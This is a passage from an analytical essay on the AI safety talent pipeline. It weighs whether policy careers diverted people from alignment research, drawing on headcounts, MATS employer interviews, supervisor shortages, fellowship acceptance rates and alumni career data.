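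The 100 people in the table who work on evaluations already have most of the skills that empirical alignment research needs. If a third of them would otherwise have worked on alignment, then alignment lost 33 people to evaluations, as many as it would have lost to policy if 7% of the 2025 policy workforce would otherwise have worked on alignment. Evaluations also attracted much of the funding, including, by one count, about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024, so people who wanted paid technical work had an obvious reason to go there.

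AI companies' ordinary research was an even bigger competitor for talent. Another commenter on McAleese's 2025 post compared his figures with estimates of the number of people making AI more capable, and thought the number was growing by 30–40% a year. If that's right, technical safety, which grew by 21% a year, became smaller relative to capabilities research even as it doubled. Aschenbrenner had pointed to the same competitor in 2023 in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*.

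The case that policy drew talent away from alignment research is strongest for alignment theory. In 2022 McAleese counted ten technical researchers at MIRI and two at ARC. In 2025 he treated MIRI's technical side as having closed in 2024, and listed five people there under advocacy. His 2025 count for all of theory was no larger than his 2022 count for those two organisations, though the technical field had doubled. It isn't clear how many of MIRI's ten went into policy, or whether some continued theory work elsewhere. But MIRI had accounted for nearly half the people in the 2022 and 2025 theory groups combined, so losing even a few of them to policy would have been serious. MIRI had also become pessimistic about its research before it turned towards policy, and theorists elsewhere had a different reason to leave. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post thought theory was in a slump because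 people found it hard to see how it applied to language models, which companies had built largely by trial and error.

Policy can also draw people away from alignment while they still count as technical in McAleese's table. Half of the 100 people in evaluations worked at the UK AI Security Institute. If a researcher stops working on how to make models honest and starts testing them for a government, the 15% calculation doesn't count the move. Whether to call this a loss to policy or to another branch of safety research is partly a matter of taste. The researcher may also keep doing alignment research inside the government, as some of Irving's team did.

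## What organisations could not hire, and where trainees went

Headcounts cover people who already had jobs. To know what alignment lost when someone chose policy, we also need to know whether an alignment team had a post for them and whether anyone else could have filled it.

### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS needs to find jobs for its trainees, so it asks employers whom they want to hire. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It sorts researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Christiano and Shlegeris, link theory to experiments and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and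 projects, or at explaining the work.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research, according to funders | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted another Connector. The founder of a small nonprofit was usually one, and the nonprofit needed people to test the founder's ideas. But many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become Connectors. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" around "who don't actually have very good ideas".

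A mathematician who could have been happy in either alignment theory or governance research probably resembled an aspiring Connector, and in 2024 employers had more of those than they could use. Losing Amplifiers to policy may have been more serious that year, especially those who could have become managers. Policy organisations also want people who understand the technology, explain it clearly and get on with colleagues. Several growing technical organisations told yams and colleagues that strong research vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise, so they looked for good collaborators first.

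Amplifiers are also the easiest type to replace, though. Organisations often hired them from other fields, with little background in AI safety. An engineer from another field might need six months or more of study, and hiring a ready-made Connector from outside was nearly impossible. So losing an average aspiring theorist did little harm in 2024, but losing one of the few who would have started a successful line of research could have done a great deal. Nobody could reliably tell them apart in advance. Most interviewees thought it took weeks of conversation with several experts.

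### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman held another 23 interviews for MATS, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. By then technical organisations complained mainly of a shortage of senior people who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can guide only a few newcomers well, so an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm the seniors it has. Many organisations therefore hired only people who needed hardly any supervision, even when they had money to hire more. A few larger ones had room for more staff but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits.

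A bad hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers relied heavily on having worked with someone or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to academic references because professors routinely call their students brilliant. This preference favours fellowships, which let a mentor watch someone work for three months. Some employers thought even that was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

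MATS held fewer interviews about governance, so its findings there are weaker. The main gap was knowledge of how government works, preferably from having worked in it. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Candidates also needed to build relationships with people who disagreed with them and to accept partial wins. If this is right, a researcher who moved straight from a laboratory into policy did not fill the role that policy organisations found hardest to hire for. The move could take a useful person from alignment and leave them less useful in policy, at least for the first year or two.

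80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* gave a similar account of the technical field in January 2026. It listed research managers, executives, founders, fieldbuilders, communicators and mid-career professionals as hard to find. Research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research rather than manage it. They need some familiarity with the research but don't have to be great researchers, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Someone who had run a team of 30 or more could be very useful even without much experience of AI.

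If organisations can hire managers from outside the field, it matters less that policy has recruited a few technically minded people. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 article on generalist staff, thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years to acquire. That applies much more to managing an organisation than to choosing its research, because teaching a newcomer to recognise a promising experiment still requires someone who has run many of them.

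For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. The review, done in spring 2026, concluded that the field had strong training for young technical researchers and some, though less robust, training for policy. Research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Zurek found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that their graduates numbered in the mid-hundreds each year. At least a few of these fellowships had left places empty despite plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants met their requirements.

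A single year produces three to four times as many research fellows as the 604 technical people McAleese counted in 2025. Some fellows attend more than one programme, some fellowships may cover governance research, and McAleese's count was probably low. Even so, the technical field cannot hire most of these people soon unless it grows much faster than it has.

These sources agree partly because they share informants. The 80,000 Hours article reports a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, and Zurek warned that the review relied heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking. Zurek had been in the field for only four months. Sam Clarke's 2023 post was still the most comprehensive public source Zurek found on what policy organisations needed, although some newer, unpublished data suggested a need for people who combined technical and policy knowledge and for experienced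 political operators. So the evidence that alignment lacks supervisors is fairly good, but there is little evidence about what policy lacks.

### What one lost applicant costs

Suppose *A* is the number of able people who want alignment posts, *M* is the number of supervisors, and *s* is how many people each can supervise. Then, roughly,

**junior researchers employed = the smaller of A and s × M**

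Twenty supervisors who each take four people can support 80 juniors. If 200 able people want those posts and ten of them go into policy, all 80 posts are still filled. If a supervisor goes into policy, the field loses four posts and the supervisor's own research. If there are only 60 able people, losing ten of them means ten fewer researchers, while losing one supervisor still leaves room for all 60, because the other 19 can take 76.

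The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the first case much better. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research was growing only 1.25-fold, close to McAleese's estimate for the technical field. At those rates the number of applicants per working researcher rises by 44% a year. Applications from prospective mentors were growing even faster, at 2.2-fold a year, which fits less well. Some of them may not have had enough experience, and supervising a fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than running a permanent team. But the field may have more potential supervisors than employers think, and too few organisations to employ them.

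The formula ignores differences in ability, so alignment does lose something when the best applicant chooses policy and the next best takes the post. For a typical applicant the difference is probably small. An unsigned analysis of applications to MATS (2026) compared what people submitted with how mentors later rated them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. Since only successful applicants have ratings, these figures understate how well applications separate good candidates from bad across the whole pool. Near the cut-off, however, selectors seem to choose almost at random among people of similar promise.

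If the best researchers contribute 50 or 100 times as much as the median, as Larsen and colleagues thought plausible, a long queue of good applicants can't replace one of them. So although losing most juniors does little harm when supervisors are scarce, losing one who would have become an exceptional researcher could still do significant harm.

### Were supervisors already the limit in 2017–2022?

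Nobody ran comparable interviews then. 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders in 2017 and 2018, but it asked about broad skills, and most respondents worked outside alignment. There is some indirect evidence, but it is mixed.

Early applicants had less competition. When MATS first held open applications, in summer 2022, it took 31 trainees, about a third of those who applied, which implies around 90 applicants. One more good applicant was much more likely to improve that cohort than the summer 2026 one, which drew about 2,200. MATS still turned away about 60 people in 2022. In 2018 MATS did not exist, and a graduate who wanted to learn alignment research had to persuade one of a few dozen busy people to help.

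A student who chose policy in 2018 may not have left an alignment post empty that year. The larger loss came later, when there were fewer mentors to train new researchers. Suppose ten able people went into policy in 2018 who would otherwise have found places in alignment. If a quarter of them had become mentors by 2023, and each had taken four trainees a year for three years, they would have provided 30 training places. Assume 80% of those trainees would have stayed in the field, and that half of those who stayed would have got in some other way. By 2026 alignment would then be short of 22 people, the original ten and 12 trainees, or about 4% of McAleese's 2025 technical count. Two or three of the original ten would have been mentors, and a graduate looking for a supervisor would notice their absence more than the overall shortage.

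Early diversion could therefore have contributed to the shortage of seniors. But a fast-growing field will be short of them anyway. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody ever leaves, the share of its people with at least five years' experience is

**1 / 1.25⁵ ≈ 33%**

and the share with at least eight years is 17%. In practice people do leave, many of them never want to supervise anyone, and the number of applicants has grown much faster than the field.

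In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd blames caution within the field, arguing that training programmes arrived later than they were needed and that grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. An influential 2022 memo warned that building a mass movement would dilute the quality of the field. AI companies, meanwhile, were doubling or tripling in size each year. Kidd runs a training programme and admits having a stake in the argument. Still, starting a programme like MATS in 2018 would probably have produced more of today's mentors than keeping ten people out of policy.

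### Clay's complaint about research training

In August 2025, Clay (2025) complained in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* of nearly the opposite problem to the usual worry that policy took people from research. After about 30 hours of looking into the subject, Clay had found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and governance, but only three were for people who did not want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a recent survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

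Clay thought this had several bad effects. A newcomer who sees a ladder of research fellowships assumes that research is the way in and spends months applying for places that very few people get, as Clay had done without success after finishing a selective programme for school-leavers. Those who get in become more committed to the field, so they make up a large share of the people available when an advocacy group or a new organisation needs staff. Employers then prefer them to an outsider with better management experience because they see a research fellowship as proof of commitment. Many people in policy and leadership therefore got there by being good at research, and may now be using their second-best skill. Clay argued that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government.

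If Clay is right, some of the people who appear to have left alignment for policy were never especially suited to alignment. They took research training because hardly any other training existed, and moved when a job that suited them better came up. Counting each of them as a lost researcher would overstate how much talent alignment research lost.

However, Clay's research category includes research on governance. Several of the programmes he counted as research teach people to write about regulation, and Zurek's later count of policy fellowships was much higher. Clay identified mainly a shortage of training for advocates, managers and communicators, and his count is less convincing as evidence that the field neglected policy as a whole.

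A commenter who had done a lot of hiring disagreed with much of the post. They wrote that quite a lot of effort already went into training people for government, and that nobody knew how to train people in strategy. Clay had imagined two candidates for a senior management job, a former MATS fellow who had risen to research manager and a business-school graduate who had discovered AI safety in mid-career. The commenter would choose the former fellow, arguing that a researcher could learn to manage people adequately but a manager could not learn enough about the technology to set good priorities. They also thought commitment was not hard to demonstrate, since candidates who had it would find it difficult to hide.

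A former civil servant who now did research in mathematics agreed. They had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and every student dropped out. Others sided with Clay. An organiser of the ML4Good training camps said they had started a governance version for this reason, and another commenter pointed out that researchers have more chances to show commitment because more programmes are open to them.

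The argument about training weakens the case for dismissing diversion. If researchers can become managers or policy specialists but hardly anyone can go the other way, every growing part of the field will recruit from the researchers, and few people will move back to replace them. Training more managers from outside would ease this, and programmes have begun to try. GovAI opened an Applied Track in 2026 for people working in policy, communications, advocacy and operations. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes a new track for autumn 2026, which MATS started because it thought there were now more good ideas than managers who could carry them out.

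### How hard it was to get in

Published acceptance rates, at least for fellowships in recent years, give little support to the idea that some people chose policy because it was easier to enter.

| Programme | Mainly | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, before late 2024 | Technical | – | about 15% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Technical | about 120 offers | about 5% |
| GovAI fellowships in London | Policy | 40–50, twice a year | 0.5% |

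The 15% comes from a comment by Kidd, who added that many of those rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find anything better to do. The 0.5% comes from GovAI's job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. At that rate, a cohort of 45 would need about 9,000 applicants, six times the 1,500 GovAI reported in another advertisement. Either applications rose very sharply or the two figures measure different things. With 1,500 applicants, the rate would be 3%, still lower than at MATS.

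A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a programme is harder to get into. Policy fellowships may attract more applicants who have no chance, since anyone can claim an interest in regulation, while fewer people apply to do machine learning research without having done any. Still, GovAI's fellows have included senior officials, software engineers and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee, so a new graduate may face stiff competition. A strong mathematician whom MATS rejected in 2026 could not count on finding a place in policy instead.

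### Where the trainees went

In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working to make AI more capable. That leaves about 15 people for everything else, including policy jobs and unrelated academic work, so at most about a fifth of respondents had gone into policy, and probably far fewer.

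Only 46% of alumni replied, and people who have left a field are less likely to fill in a survey about it. Of those who replied, 78% worked in alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the others did and 90% if all of them did, though both extremes are about equally unlikely.

Of the 29% doing independent research, some had presumably chosen independence, but others were living on short grants. One wrote that after years of applying for AI safety jobs they had begun to doubt that they were adding anything, and that short grants had become too stressful. People like this were trained, willing and already in the field. While employers could not hire them, another junior applicant would mostly have added to the number of people waiting for the same jobs.

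A few answers do show people being drawn towards policy. One respondent wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government. Another was considering governance because it seemed to have "a huge lack of technical knowledge/experience", which is the kind of move that people worried about diversion have in mind. A third said that without MATS they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that this change was for the better. MATS says that many respondents were considering government and policy work but doesn't say how many.

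MATS's later figures cover more people but give less detail about which field they chose. In mid-2026 MATS reported 527 alumni and said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. On a later page, MATS said that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni were in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". Neither source gives a response rate or separates policy from technical work. A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, but those who chose to answer were mostly engaged and successful, so it is better evidence of what good outcomes look like than of how common they are.

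Chris Clay also collected the best available data on both fields together. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety, a category that included governance. Around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The data covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and several readers found it surprisingly high.

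Clay's figures on people who attended two programmes are more useful for assessing diversion. Thirteen people attended both MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme, nine attended MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven attended MATS and ARENA, a technical training course. On the governance side, GovAI shared 13 people with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. Among programmes that place people in policy, Talos shared the most people with MATS, at four. MATS and GovAI, the two largest programmes in the data, are not among the ten pairs with the most people in common, so presumably no more than four people attended both.

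Most people, then, had already chosen between policy and alignment research by the time they reached a fellowship. If policy diverted many of them, it must have done so earlier, when they were students choosing a degree or a first job, or later, when they were established researchers like Irving. Clay's data cannot show the earlier diversions, because students who went straight to a policy school do not appear in MATS's records.

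No policy programme seems to have published a survey like MATS's. GovAI says its alumni have gone on to influential roles in the American, British and EU governments and at AI companies, but doesn't say what share went to each. Some technical programmes don't report careers either. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have been through its fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it, but these figures don't show where fellows went on to work. Each programme could fill the gap by asking its alumni what they would be doing if the other field had not existed.

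### Automation and the bar for newcomers

Employers told MATS in late 2025 that AI was changing whom they wanted to hire. Some teams at leading AI companies said that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and that AI agents now built entire features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed and could say how to fix it. Junior engineers tended to accept the code they were given, and their colleagues sometimes had to rewrite it later.

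These employers thought automation would raise the standard newcomers had to meet, whereas many people had expected it to help newcomers by doing the difficult parts for them. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks, and more people who could choose good problems, judge the results and direct a group of AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought Connectors, whom hardly anyone had wanted to hire in 2024, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

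When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, for example, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. But AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments as well as running them, so good research judgement may not stay scarce for as long as employers expect.

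Alignment research now loses even less than it did in 2024 when an extra junior programmer goes into policy, since an AI system can do more of what that person would have done. It may lose more when a theorist with original ideas leaves for policy, because AI systems can now test those ideas. Alignment organisations may soon want back some of the people who gave up on theory around 2020 for lack of jobs and went into governance research, as well as anyone who learned to manage people and set priorities in a policy job.
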